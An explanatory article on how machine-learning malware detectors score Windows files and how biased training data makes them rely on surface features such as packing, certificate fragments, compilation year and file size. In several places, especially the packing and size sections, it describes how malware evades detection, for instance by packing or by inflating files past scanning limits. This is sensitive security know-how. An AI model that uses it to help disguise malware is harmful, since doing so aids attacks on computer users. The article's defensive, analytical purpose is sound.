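# Why machine-learning malware detectors change their verdicts over file size, code length and other surface features

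## How a learned detector turns a file into a verdict

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or encrypting a company's files for ransom. Antivirus products try to stop it before it runs, but there is too much of it to inspect by hand. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that two security organisations each registered more than 400,000 new malicious programs a day in 2022. Antivirus products therefore rely partly on learned detectors, programs that label files malicious or harmless using rules fitted to labelled examples.

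A learned detector measures attributes of a file and computes how closely their combination resembles past malware and past harmless software, without using a definition of harm. Some of those attributes relate to what the program can do, such as the system functions it calls. Others are incidental, such as the file's size, the length of its code and the compiler that produced it. A developer can change these incidental attributes without changing what the program does, and the verdict may change as a result.

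Most of the detectors discussed here use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. The alternative is to run the program in an isolated machine and record its behaviour, but this takes far more computing, and some malware can detect that it is being observed and hide its malicious behaviour. Static analysis takes little computing and happens early enough to prevent harm, but it has to infer the program's behaviour from the file's contents.

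### A Windows program on disk

Windows programs come as PE (Portable Executable) files. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) released measurements of 1.1 million such files for training detectors and printed the record of one, which serves as the example here. The file is a small program of 33,334 bytes that appeared in January 2017, and the dataset does not label it malicious or benign.

The layout follows a specification by Microsoft (2017). The file starts with a stub left over from MS-DOS, which prints a message if someone tries to run the program there. The headers come next and record the type of processor, the time of creation, the version of the linker (the tool that assembled the final file) and the total size of the code. In the specimen, the creation time is in April 2013 and the code size is 3,584 bytes. The sections follow the headers and hold the file's contents. Code is usually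 in a section named .text, data in others, and resources such as icons and menus in .rsrc. An import table lists the functions that the program uses from Windows libraries, of which the specimen has 41.

Sections rarely fill the space they occupy, because a section's size on disk must be a multiple of a fixed unit, according to Microsoft's reference for section headers. That unit is 512 bytes by default, according to Microsoft's *IMAGE_OPTIONAL_HEADER32 structure (winnt.h)*. The specimen's code section needs 3,270 bytes in memory and takes up 3,584 on disk, or seven units. The remaining 314 bytes are slack bytes, filler that does nothing, but the header's figure for code size includes them.

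Two more regions can lie beyond the last section. The format allows extra bytes at the end of the file, which *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) calls the overlay. It often holds debugging information, which a vendor can remove without affecting the program. The specimen is unsigned, but a signed program also carries a signature block, which holds a digest of the file encrypted with a key that only the publisher has. Anyone can recompute the digest to check whether the covered parts have changed. The computation skips the signature block, so a publisher can sign a finished program, which makes the file larger without changing the code.

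Packing changes a file much more thoroughly. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that unpacks it when it runs. The result behaves like the original but looks nothing like it on disk, and most of its contents look random. The usual measure of that randomness is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i. H is 0 when all bytes are identical and 8 when all 256 values are equally common. The specimen's code section has an H of 6.37, while compressed and encrypted data come close to 8.

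Malware authors pack their programs to hinder analysis. Dambra and colleagues found a known packer or a related protection tool on 22% of 67,000 malware samples, most often the free packer UPX. Many harmless programs are packed too, so packing alone is weak evidence that a file is malicious. Dambra and colleagues also warn that unrelated programs look alike after going through the same packer, so a detector may learn to recognize the packer instead of the program inside. In their own experiments, though, they found no correlation between packing and classification accuracy.

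### From the file to a score

There are two main ways to turn all this into a number. In the older design, engineers decide in advance what to measure. EMBER's measurements fall into eight groups:

| Feature group | What it records | In the specimen |
|---|---|---|
| General | File size, counts of imports and exports, presence of a signature | 33,334 bytes, 41 imports, unsigned |
| Header | Creation time, linker version, code size | April 2013, linker 11.0, 3,584 bytes |
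| Imports | Libraries and functions borrowed | GetTickCount from KERNEL32.dll, among others |
| Exports | Functions offered to other programs | None |
| Sections | Name, size and entropy of each section | .text, entropy 6.37 |
| Byte histogram | How often each byte value occurs | 3,818 zero bytes |
| Byte-entropy histogram | Which byte values occur in orderly or random-looking stretches | A 16 × 16 grid of counts |
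| Strings | Number and length of readable strings, counts of web addresses and file paths | 170 strings, no web addresses |

There is no fixed number of library and function names, so a hashing rule assigns each name to one of a limited set of slots. Every file then becomes a list of 2,351 numbers. The list includes file size and code size alongside the imported functions, with nothing to mark the two sizes as less relevant to harm.

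Anderson and Roth fed the list to gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of comparisons, such as whether the code size is below some value or the entropy of a section is above another, that ends at a leaf holding a number. Training builds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. Their model had 100 trees with 31 leaves each. To score a file, the program runs it through every tree, adds up the 100 leaf values it reaches and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.

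The other design works on the raw bytes instead of chosen measurements. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known example, MalConv, a neural network built for files of up to about two million bytes. The network first replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers, because a byte's numeric value means little on its own. The same value may be a letter in one place and part of an instruction in another. The network then cuts the file into windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters, which are learned patterns, to each window. A filter's output measures how strongly the window matches its pattern. The network keeps only each filter's highest output in the file, and a final stage combines these 128 values into a score.

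The maximum is the same wherever a pattern occurs, which is useful because a PE file's contents can sit in almost any order. It also preserves a feature that occurs only once, such as malicious code hidden inside an otherwise ordinary program, which an average over the whole file would dilute. Because only the maximum is kept, at most 128 windows determine the score of a file that may contain 4,000. When Raff and colleagues traced those windows in 224 files, 58 to 61% lay in the header, even though the network had processed the whole file.

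Detectors that use hand-chosen features have performed well compared with those that read raw bytes. On EMBER's test files, the decision trees caught 98.2% of malware and MalConv caught 97.3%, both at settings that misjudged under 1% of harmless files. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes how later raw-byte detectors moved from MalConv's type of network to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Some recent detectors have a language model read a written description of the file.

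### From the score to a verdict

The score is not yet a decision. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the detector calls a file malicious if its score reaches that threshold. The choice trades one kind of error against another. EMBER's test set held 100,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless files, so the rates that Anderson and Roth report convert easily into approximate counts:

| Threshold | Malicious files flagged | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Harmless files passed |
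|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.871 | 92,990 | 7,010 | 100 | 99,900 |
| A lower value | 98,200 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 99,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, about 93% in the upper row and 98.2% in the lower. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless files that it flags, 0.1% in the upper row and 1% in the lower. Both rows come from the same model and the same scores. The detector labels a file that scores 0.86 harmless at the upper row's threshold, but would label it malicious at any threshold of 0.86 or less.

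Nearly all the files on an ordinary computer are harmless, so even an FPR of 1% produces many false alarms. A scan of 100,000 clean files would raise 1,000. Many uses therefore require an FPR below 0.1%, and a TPR means little without the corresponding FPR.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate malicious files from harmless ones, without setting a threshold. It is the chance that a random malicious file scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three malicious files score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and two harmless ones score 0.60 and 0.10. The malicious file scores higher in five of the six malicious-harmless pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. The trees' AUROC on EMBER exceeded 0.999.

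A detector can rank files well and still misclassify many of them if its cut-off score is badly placed. Raff and colleagues trained MalConv with and without a penalty meant to curb overfitting. On test files from a separate source, the penalty raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.1%, but AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank malicious files above benign ones, rose only from 0.984 to 0.985. The extra errors without the penalty therefore came mainly from a badly placed cut-off. Cut-offs also have to be adjusted again as software changes.

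*EMBER2024*, the successor to EMBER, is the usual reference for current accuracy. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained boosted trees on 52 weeks of files in six formats, the large majority of them Windows programs, and tested them on files from the following twelve weeks. The model detected 94.48% of the 303,000 malicious test files at a false positive rate of 1%, missing roughly 16,700. Testing on later files is fairer than using a random split because a deployed detector always faces software newer than its training data.

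The figure still somewhat overstates how well the detector works. The labels come from other antivirus products. A file counted as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it at a later scan, and as harmless if none did. Files in between, presumably the hard ones, were left out. Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 malicious files that every product had missed at first. They mixed these with the harmless test files and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most malware with few false alarms. The area fell to 0.57, from 0.997 on the ordinary test set. Part of such a fall is expected because malware made up only a small share of the mixture. But a similar mixture with even fewer malicious files, all from families absent from the training data, gave 0.90, so the evasive files themselves caused most of the fall.

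### Signatures, reputation and the cloud

Antivirus products used to depend on detection signatures, which are unrelated to a publisher's digital signature. A detection signature is a rule, traditionally written by an analyst, that matches a known piece or small family of malware. These rules are precise and their matches are easy to explain, but they often miss new malware, even when it does the same things as the old. A learned detector judges a program by its resemblance to known examples, so it can catch malware that nobody has seen before, but it can also flag a harmless program that resembles malware.

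Since the two methods fail on different files, products run both, along with several other checks. According to Microsoft, Microsoft Defender Antivirus runs small models on the device that return a verdict within milliseconds. The device also runs heuristic rules, which look for traits resembling those of known malware, and an emulator that unpacks suspicious programs. If these checks are inconclusive, the device sends a description of the file to Microsoft's servers, where larger models combine their results. The servers can also request the whole file, run it in a sandbox, and look up its reputation, meaning what is already known about the file and where it came from. Reputation can settle cases that the file's bytes cannot, because static analysis cannot recover a file's history. Since reputation can change, a product's verdict can change too, even when the file and the learned detector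 stay the same.

### Fair evidence and accidents of the data

A surface feature is a measurable attribute of a file, such as its size or compiler, that can change without changing what the program does. The specimen's surface features include its creation time, its 314 slack bytes and its missing digital signature. A shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, is a surface feature that separates malware from benign files in the training data but does not make a file malicious.

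In a pilot for *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) found that the year of compilation alone separated malicious from harmless files with an AUROC of 0.83, and the name of the compiler toolchain did nearly as well. Their main malware collection dated from 2019 and 2020, and their harmless files came from separately gathered software packages and Windows installation images. A detector could therefore have scored fairly well by learning which collection a file belonged to. Basciano and colleagues removed both attributes before giving the files to any model.

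Other surface features are better grounds for a verdict. Microsoft tells software developers that Defender weighs the reputation of the certificate behind a digital signature. This is reasonable because the signature identifies a publisher, whose reputation is at stake. Packing is a less clear case. In the same advice, Microsoft accepts that disguising code has legitimate uses but says that many of the techniques serve only to avoid antivirus detection. A detector that counts packing against a file is using a real sign of how malware authors work, but it will be unfair to an honest developer who packs a program to make it smaller.

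A surface feature can reasonably be treated as fair evidence, rather than an accident of the data, if it is associated with malware for a reason that would also hold for files from other sources and later years. Requiring the feature to cause harm would rule out all of these attributes, since none of them makes a program harmful. The year of compilation in the pilot fails the test because a different choice of harmless software could have erased or reversed the difference. A good score on held-out files from the same collection doesn't show that a feature passes, because those files contain the same accidental association.

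## What detectors learn from biased collections of files

Around 2012 Adobe released a free malware classifier that judged Windows programs from seven numbers, including the size of a file's resources and the number of its sections. It was trained on about 100,000 malicious files and 16,000 harmless ones, and most of the harmless ones came from Windows itself. In 2016 Seymour and Nicholas suggested that the tool had therefore learned to separate files that come with Windows from all others, rather than malware from harmless files. Anderson and Roth repeated the suggestion when they introduced EMBER, and ran the tool on their own test files, where it flagged 53% of the harmless programs and missed 8% of the malware. Those rates fit the suggestion, since a detector that accepts only files that come with Windows would flag most other software, harmful or not. But the tool's training data were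 also out of date by then, so Anderson and Roth left the cause open.

Adobe's data is imbalanced because volunteers and companies share malware freely, but copyright law often prevents researchers from passing on harmless programs. A Windows installation supplies thousands of harmless programs at once, so researchers have often paired Windows files with malware from a sharing site. Any trace of where a file came from then predicts its label, such as the publisher's name, the publisher's usual compiler or, as in the pilot by Basciano and colleagues, the year of compilation.

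Suppose that half of a detector's training files are malware, and that some fragment of text occurs in 90% of the harmless files and 1% of the malware. Among training files with the fragment, harmless ones outnumber malicious ones by 90 to 1. Among files without it, about 91% are malicious. Training will give the fragment a large weight because it separates the two groups so well. Now suppose the detector runs on a computer whose harmless programs come from other publishers, and only 2% of them contain the fragment. For the other 98%, the missing fragment pushes the detector's score strongly towards malware. The detector still catches malware, so the fault appears mainly as false alarms.

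*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two faults that combine in such a case. The first is sampling bias, which means that the collected data do not represent the data the detector will meet in use. The second is spurious correlation. For example, if most of the recorded attacks come from one region of a network, a model may learn that region's addresses and nothing general about attacks. Sampling bias often causes spurious correlations, and Arp and colleagues advise against mixing data from incompatible sources.

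### Windows or not Windows

The best measurement of the Windows problem comes from *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification* (Raff, Zak and colleagues, 2016), a study from the year before MalConv. It examined detectors built on byte n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive bytes. Earlier papers had reported accuracies of 95% or better with such detectors, and Raff and colleagues wanted to know why they worked so well. The main detector used six-byte sequences. It recorded which of 200,000 common sequences occurred in a file, added up a learned weight for each one present and converted the sum to a probability. A penalty during training forced most of the weights to zero, so the sequences with nonzero weights showed what the detector relied on.

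The researchers assembled two collections and kept them separate. The first was built like those in most earlier work, with 175,875 malicious training files from the sharing site Virus Share and 269,431 harmless ones, all but 1,195 of them from Windows installations. The second came from an industry partner and held 200,000 training files of each kind. The partner had sampled it to resemble what is often found on desktop computers, leaving out Microsoft's own programs. A third source, Open Malware, supplied malicious files for testing only.

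| Test files | Detector trained on Windows and Virus Share files | Detector trained on the partner's files |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 8 and held-out Virus Share files, accuracy | 99.7% | 87.3% |
| Partner's held-out files, accuracy | 68.1% | 94.5% |
| Open Malware, share caught | 96.9% | 81.1% |

The accuracies give both classes equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. The first detector looked almost perfect on files from its own collection and did poorly on the partner's. None of the Open Malware files came from Windows, so a detector could catch them all by calling every file that didn't come from Windows malicious. The first detector's 96.9% on Open Malware therefore doesn't show that it had learned something general about malware.

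The weights support this reading. When Raff and colleagues set the penalty at its strongest, the remaining sequences included pieces of the phrase "Microsoft Corporation", which most Windows programs contain. Windows stores such text with two bytes per character, so a six-byte sequence covers three letters. A detector trained on this collection reached 91% accuracy with an average of only ten sequences in cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data for testing. Ten short byte sequences probably could not capture what hundreds of thousands of programs do.

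Perhaps the clearest evidence comes from the 1,195 harmless training files that were not Microsoft's. The detector had seen their correct labels, yet it flagged 39% of those from the programming toolkits Cygwin and MinGW and 43% of those from a freeware site. Training won't break a shortcut if the exceptions are too few to affect the total error much, and these files made up less than half a percent of the harmless class.

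The detector trained on the partner's files was better but still limited. Its accuracy fell by seven points on the Windows and Virus Share files, and it missed almost a fifth of Open Malware. Its strongest sequences were pieces of names such as KERNEL32.DLL, which relate to the Windows functions a program uses. These names are more closely related to a program's behaviour than a copyright notice is, but they are still text, and the detector could have obtained them more simply by reading the import table. Raff and colleagues also warn against pooling the two collections and testing on a random part of the combined set, because this would conceal the biases of both.

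It is harder to say how common such faults are in published work. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on malware and other problems from leading security conferences. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), the shorter version of their study, reports sampling bias in 60% of the papers and spurious correlations in 20%. The second figure may well be too low, because researchers often treat their models as black boxes and never find the correlations.

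Recent datasets vary in how much of this bias they contain. *Delphi Scanner* (2026) takes most of its data from a collection that contains both malicious and harmless files. To increase diversity and reduce bias, it adds 20,000 files from Virus Share, all malicious, and 5,000 from a Windows system folder, all harmless. The source of each added file therefore perfectly predicts its label, although the added files make up only about a tenth of the data. *SAGEGAN* (2026) takes its malware and its harmless files from different collections, but restricts both to the same range of file sizes so that size alone is less predictive of the label.

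*EXE-Bench* (2026) trains all the detectors it compares on the EMBER files, which date from 2017 or earlier. EMBER's harmless and malicious files were both available through VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, so the two classes are less crudely divided by source. But labelling also filtered the files. Anderson and Roth accepted a file as malicious only if more than 40 products flagged it, and as harmless only if none did. They call the result a relatively easy dataset. The rule also excludes any harmless program that even one product flags by mistake, which is especially likely to happen with packed programs.

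### Packing as a substitute for malice

Even if all the files come from one place, the two classes may differ in how their developers processed them. In 2020 Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, published the most thorough experiments on packing. In files that an antivirus company had collected from its customers, at least 75% of the malware was packed. So was a large share of the harmless software, up to 50% depending on the period. (The 22% that Dambra and colleagues found in malware counts only known packers and related tools, while the company also ran the files and watched for unpacking.)

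Aghakhani and colleagues used two sets of files. The first held 50,724 programs from 2017: 4,396 unpacked harmless ones, 12,647 packed harmless ones and 33,681 packed malicious ones. They built the second by running all these programs through nine commercial and free packers, except where a packer could not handle a program. This gave them harmless and malicious programs packed by the same packer. Their detector, a random forest (a large group of decision trees that vote), used 56,543 measurements of each file.

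In the simplest experiment, every harmless training file was unpacked and every malicious one was packed. The resulting detector wrongly flagged 2.64% of new unpacked harmless files and 23.40% of packed ones. In another experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues used four packers for the harmless training files and the other five for the malware, then swapped the two groups of packers in the test files. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how they had divided the packers. Guessing would have scored 50%, but the detector did far worse because it had learned which packers went with which label. Packers are also easy to tell apart, since a model trained only to name the packer was right more than 99.9% of the time.

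Adding packed harmless files to the training data greatly reduced false alarms on packed programs. A detector trained without any flagged 99.76% of the harmless programs that had gone through the nine packers. When all the harmless training files were packed, the rate fell to 16.03%. But in a parallel experiment on the original files, false alarms on unpacked programs rose from 3.18% to 16.24% as packed files replaced unpacked ones in the harmless half of the training data.

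Detectors can judge packed programs because most packers leave parts of the original file in place. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained and tested a detector on one packer at a time, its false positive and false negative rates stayed below 10% for each of the nine packers. Many packers keep the Rich header, a record of the tools that built the program, and a detector using only that record was 89% accurate on programs packed with Themida. Others preserve resource headers or a few imported functions. Some of these traces are informative only when the detector handles a single packer. For example, the amount of initialised data declared in the header was larger in malware than in benign programs for five packers, but smaller for three.

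Detectors that rely on the parts of a file that survive packing can fail when a new packer treats those parts differently. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a detector on files from eight packers at a time and tested it on files from the ninth. The false alarm rate ranged from 5% when the ninth packer was Petite to 83% when it was kkrunchy. In the kkrunchy test, the detector relied on version information in the resources, which the other packers usually keep and kkrunchy removes. A detector trained on all nine packers still missed about 42% of the malware among the packed files in the original collection. This last test is probably the closest to practice, because malware authors often write their own packers.

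In another test, Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program, leaving no behavioural information for static analysis to find. A detector still reached 73% accuracy, almost entirely from file size and entropy, because the harmless files in the collection happened to be larger. Without those two measurements, and with a balanced choice of the others, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance.

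The bias can also pass from one detector to the next. In February 2019 Aghakhani and colleagues submitted files packed with nine packers to VirusTotal and examined the verdicts of six products that, according to their makers or VirusTotal, relied on machine learning and static analysis. For every packer, each product flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless programs. Researchers often take their training labels from VirusTotal, so packed harmless programs can enter a dataset labeled as malware, and a detector trained on that dataset can learn to make the same mistake.

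### What replaces packing when packing stops being useful

A detector that can no longer rely on packing might learn to use behaviour or some other shortcut. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, tested this with the original files from the packing study. They built six mixes of 8,792 files. Packed malware made up half of each mix, and from one mix to the next they replaced more of the unpacked harmless files with packed ones. They trained TabNet, a neural network designed for tables of measurements, five times on each mix, and accuracy exceeded 90% every time.

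It is hard to tell which measurements determine a neural network's verdicts, so Mohammed and Zhang used a method called TRUSTEE. It runs files through the trained network and fits a small decision tree to the network's verdicts, ignoring the true labels. It repeats this on different samples and keeps a tree that agrees closely with the network. The tree is simple enough to read, and each feature in it gets an importance score based on how much it contributes to the tree's decisions. Mohammed and Zhang then looked up the highest-scoring features in the files, identified what the bytes were for and counted how many files of each kind contained them.

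| Mix | Unpacked harmless | Packed harmless | Packed malware | Leading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,396 | 0 | 4,396 | Compiler byte pattern |
| 2 | 3,517 | 879 | 4,396 | Certificate fragments |
| 3 | 2,637 | 1,758 | 4,396 | Certificate fragments, then text fragments |
| 4 | 1,758 | 2,637 | 4,396 | Certificate fragments, then text fragments |
| 5 | 879 | 3,517 | 4,396 | Certificate fragments |
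| 6 | 0 | 4,396 | 4,396 | Certificate and text fragments |

In the first mix, the leading feature in four of five runs was the string QQSV. These letters appear when the machine code for four instructions is read as text. The instructions save values at the start of a function, and Microsoft's compiler often produces them in that order. The string occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked harmless files but in fewer than 400 of the packed malicious ones, because packing destroys the pattern. The network could therefore use the string to tell readable compiler output from packed data.

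Once some of the harmless files were packed too, QQSV became less useful, and fragments of digital certificates replaced it as the most useful features. These fragments are short byte sequences from the signature block, where a certificate lists its issuer and other details. In one run on the third mix, the leading fragment occurred in 61% of unpacked harmless files, 67% of packed harmless files and 4% of the malware. It separates the classes whether or not a file is packed, which explains why it remained among the most useful features even in the sixth mix, where every file was packed. The text fragments came from function names, installer messages and version information. These were more common in the harmless files, and packing tends to hide them.

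Mohammed and Zhang conclude from these results that 85 to 90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. Their general conclusion is believable, but the figure is doubtful for several reasons.

The mixes contain no unpacked malware. In the first five, every unpacked file is harmless, so any sign that a file is unpacked reliably marks it as harmless. The experiments therefore show what a network learns when packing or its absence is decisive in the data, but not how much it would rely on the same features if malware came in both forms. The gap originated in the packing study, where Aghakhani and colleagues discarded 5,752 malicious files that their tools had labelled unpacked. They did so partly because a manual check of 20 found unpacking code in 18. Filling the gap would require better evidence of which malware is really unpacked.

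The importance scores describe the imitation tree, so they help explain the network only if the tree behaves like it. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calls this fidelity and measures it by how accurately the simple model reproduces the black box's outputs. Mohammed and Zhang give no fidelity figure. This omission matters most in a further experiment on EMBER, where they replaced the network with XGBoost, a program that builds boosted decision trees. In two of three runs, the imitation tree used only one feature, which had an importance of 1.0. In one of those runs, the feature was whether a program imports GetDC, a Windows drawing function. Checking for one import is unlikely to reproduce the verdicts of a model with 500 trees and over 95% accuracy. Mohammed and Zhang infer that the detector depended on one feature at a time, but an imitation tree too simple to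 reproduce the detector would give the same result.

The percentage also depends on which features count as behaviour. Mohammed and Zhang count sequences of instruction names, such as a jump followed by a move and two pushes, as behavioural. Their tables for the first, third and fifth mixes list 45 leading features, of which 13 are instruction sequences. That leaves at most 71% outside behaviour, or about 81% if each feature is weighted by its importance. The longer lists behind the tables may account for the difference. But the dividing line is doubtful, because QQSV, a sequence of four pushes, counts as a compiler artefact while very similar sequences count as behaviour, and neither kind of feature helps much in telling whether a program steals passwords.

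Certificates raise a different objection, because the publisher's reputation can make them fair evidence. Arp and colleagues note that a spurious correlation in one setting can be a valid signal in another, depending on what the system is for. A certificate is relevant to a product that decides whether to let a file run, but is a distraction in a detector meant to recognise harmful code. Even so, a byte fragment is a poor substitute for checking a signature, because it shows only that certificate text is present, not whether the signature is valid or who holds the key. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that malware such as Stuxnet carried valid signatures. Small developers who do not sign their programs face the opposite mistake, since a detector that relies on certificate text will count its absence against them.

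Mohammed and Zhang repeated the experiments with XGBoost on the original six mixes and reported the same pattern, but their five importance values for the first mix are identical to those in the TabNet table. Two different models are unlikely to agree to three decimal places in all five runs, so that part of the comparison is probably a copying error and adds no evidence. The test on EMBER is not fully independent either, because about two thirds of the files Aghakhani and colleagues started with came from EMBER.

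These objections do not affect the plain file counts, which do not depend on the imitation tree. A certificate fragment that occurs in over 60% of harmless files and 4% of malware would be useful to any detector trained on this collection, and packing the harmless files does not remove it. Removing one shortcut left another of similar strength, so balancing a single attribute is unlikely to leave a detector with only behaviour to learn.

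### Which parts of a file count for a raw-byte network

TabNet and XGBoost received measurements that people had chosen in advance, so that choice might be at fault. Perasso and colleagues studied two networks that read raw bytes, MalConv and a deeper network called BBDNN, which other researchers had already trained on EMBER. They asked how much of each verdict came from parts of a file that should not matter (the MS-DOS header, the slack bytes and the overlay) compared with the code section. They used 210 malicious files from seven families and 210 harmless ones.

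They used integrated gradients, a method that works on the network itself and needs no imitation. It begins with a baseline, here an empty file, and moves from it to the real file in small steps. At every step it measures how strongly the network's output responds to a slight change in each input. For input i, the relevance is

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the network's output, x the real file, b the baseline and α the fraction of the way from one to the other. The calculation uses the numbers the network has learned to represent each byte. Perasso and colleagues approximated the integral with 50 steps. They then squared the relevance values, added them up within each region and divided each sum by the total for the file. Squaring gives more weight to regions with a few very influential bytes, because one byte with a relevance of 3 counts as much as nine bytes with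 a relevance of 1.

| Network and files | MS-DOS header | Slack bytes | Code section | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, harmless | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0 |
| MalConv, malicious | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0 |
| BBDNN, harmless | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0 |
| BBDNN, malicious | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0 |

The code section received about half the relevance in every row. This looks more favourable than Mohammed and Zhang's result but is compatible with it, because a code section contains patterns left by the compiler as well as the program's behaviour, and QQSV itself is found there. In packed malware, the section may hold only an unpacking routine or compressed data. Perasso and colleagues took the first executable section as the code, whatever its name, so their figure shows where the influential bytes are but not what the network learned from them.

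The relevance assigned to slack bytes is harder to justify, because they do nothing when the program runs. On harmless files they received a quarter of MalConv's relevance and two fifths of BBDNN's, compared with about a tenth for each model on malware. Perasso and colleagues do not establish what makes these bytes informative. Their amount and position depend on how the linker laid out the file, so they could reflect which tools built the program, but this is a guess. The calculation also drops the sign of the relevance, so the table does not show whether the slack bytes pushed verdicts towards harmless or malicious.

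The zeros for the overlay are not reassuring, because in most of the test files the overlay lies beyond what either network can read. This version of MalConv reads only the first megabyte of a file and BBDNN only the first 100 kilobytes, while most of the test files were longer than a megabyte. Certificates are normally in the overlay too, so networks of this kind may miss the fragments that dominated Mohammed and Zhang's results simply because the file is too long. The limit also affects the other regions, because sections that fit within it contribute more to the total.

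Different ways of measuring relevance can also give different results for the same design. In the original MalConv study, most of the windows that determined a score lay in the header. In Perasso and colleagues' measurements, everything outside the four regions, including the main header, received at most a third of the relevance. The two studies used different files, trained versions of the network and definitions of relevance, so neither result refutes the other. A statement such as "half the verdict comes from the code" therefore holds only for one method on one set of files.

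The choice of files especially affects the measurements for slack bytes. All 210 harmless programs came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation, and files built by one company with similar tools may have unusually uniform filler. The figures of 0.26 and 0.41 may therefore describe how the networks treat Microsoft's programs, and they could be quite different for harmless software from other publishers. The choice cannot have created the shortcut itself, because the two networks had learned from EMBER's wider mixture.

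## How file size and code length enter the score

Adding a function to a program changes its slack bytes, the file's total size, the size of its code section and the share of the file taken up by each byte value. For some detectors, it also changes which part of the file they read.

### Sizes, shares and counts

Some detectors receive size directly. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes the EMBER measurements as a standard in academic work. They include file size, code size and the file's size in memory. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) also lists the size of the headers and the size of each section on disk and in memory. Making a program longer therefore changes several inputs at once, and a decision tree can split on any of them.

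Other measurements are divided by file size. Anderson and Roth converted EMBER's byte counts to shares of the file because file size was already a separate feature. Two files with the same mix of bytes therefore get the same shares, whatever their lengths. But a program's mix usually changes when it grows. The specimen file has 3,818 zero bytes out of 33,334, or 11.5%. If its developer added a 20,000-byte compressed picture, in which all byte values are about equally common, the share of zeros would fall to 7.3%. The other 255 shares would also change, even though the code would not.

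A program with more code usually has more strings and more of every common instruction, so a detector that uses raw counts, not divided by length, gets some information about length even if size isn't one of its inputs. Length also affects MalConv, which keeps each filter's highest output over all the windows in a file. If the existing content stays in place, adding windows can raise that maximum but never lower it, so longer files tend to have higher maximums whatever they contain.

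### Content beyond the limit

Raw-byte networks usually have a maximum input length. Perasso and colleagues examined two such networks: MalConv, which read the first megabyte of each file, and the deeper BBDNN, which read only the first 100 KB to keep training time reasonable. In *Binary-30K* (2025), a dataset of programs for several operating systems, the median Windows file is 153.3 KB, with a quarter below 56.3 KB and a quarter above 513.2 KB. BBDNN would truncate more than half of these Windows files, while MalConv would read at least three quarters of them whole.

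When a detector reads only the first part of a file, adding code can push later content past the cut-off. Suppose a 90 KB program ends with 30 KB of data, and its developer adds 20 KB of code in front of that data. BBDNN can read all of the old version, but the last 10 KB of the new one fall beyond its 100 KB limit. The score may change because of the new code, the missing data or both.

The limit also determines which differences in length the network can detect. These networks fill any unused input with a special value that no real byte has, so the amount of filler reveals the exact length of a file shorter than the limit. A 200 KB file and a 20 MB file both fill BBDNN's input completely, so the network can't use filler to tell them apart.

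Truncating files seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on average. *Bytes to Threats* trained a transformer on the first 50,000, 100,000, 150,000 or 200,000 bytes of each file, and accuracy ranged from 98.13% to 98.48%. The paper also reports a second figure, 98.35%, for what appears to be the same 50,000-byte setting, so much of that range may be ordinary variation between training runs. These averages don't rule out large changes for individual files whose informative parts lie near the limit.

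Some detectors shrink or stretch every file to a fixed length instead of truncating it. *Signal-Based Malware Classification Using 1D CNNs* (2025) resized each file to 65,536 points, so a file of 650,000 bytes lost about nine tenths of its detail. The lost detail probably matters, because in the paper's tests of sorting malware into types, a network trained on 65,536 points per file had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.518, while one trained on 16,384 points had a score of 0.174. However, the paper does not compare long files with short ones within a single network.

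In detectors that turn files into pictures, a tiny change in file size can abruptly change the input. Chen (2018), in *Deep Transfer Learning for Static Malware Classification*, treated each byte as the brightness of a pixel and chose the width of the picture from a table of file sizes. Files from 30 to 60 KB got rows of 128 pixels, and files from 60 to 100 KB got rows of 256. A file of exactly 60 KB therefore takes 480 rows of 128 pixels, while a file one byte longer takes 241 rows of 256. Chen then resized every picture to the same square. The two pictures look very different after resizing, so the extra byte rearranges almost the whole input. Chen did not measure how much this changes the score.

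A file's size can also prevent a detector from scoring it at all. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that some security tools cannot handle very large files and that VirusTotal limits the size of uploads. It lists many cases of attackers inflating their malware, in some cases to get past such limits. A skipped file raises no alarm, so to the user it may look the same as one that was scanned and found harmless.

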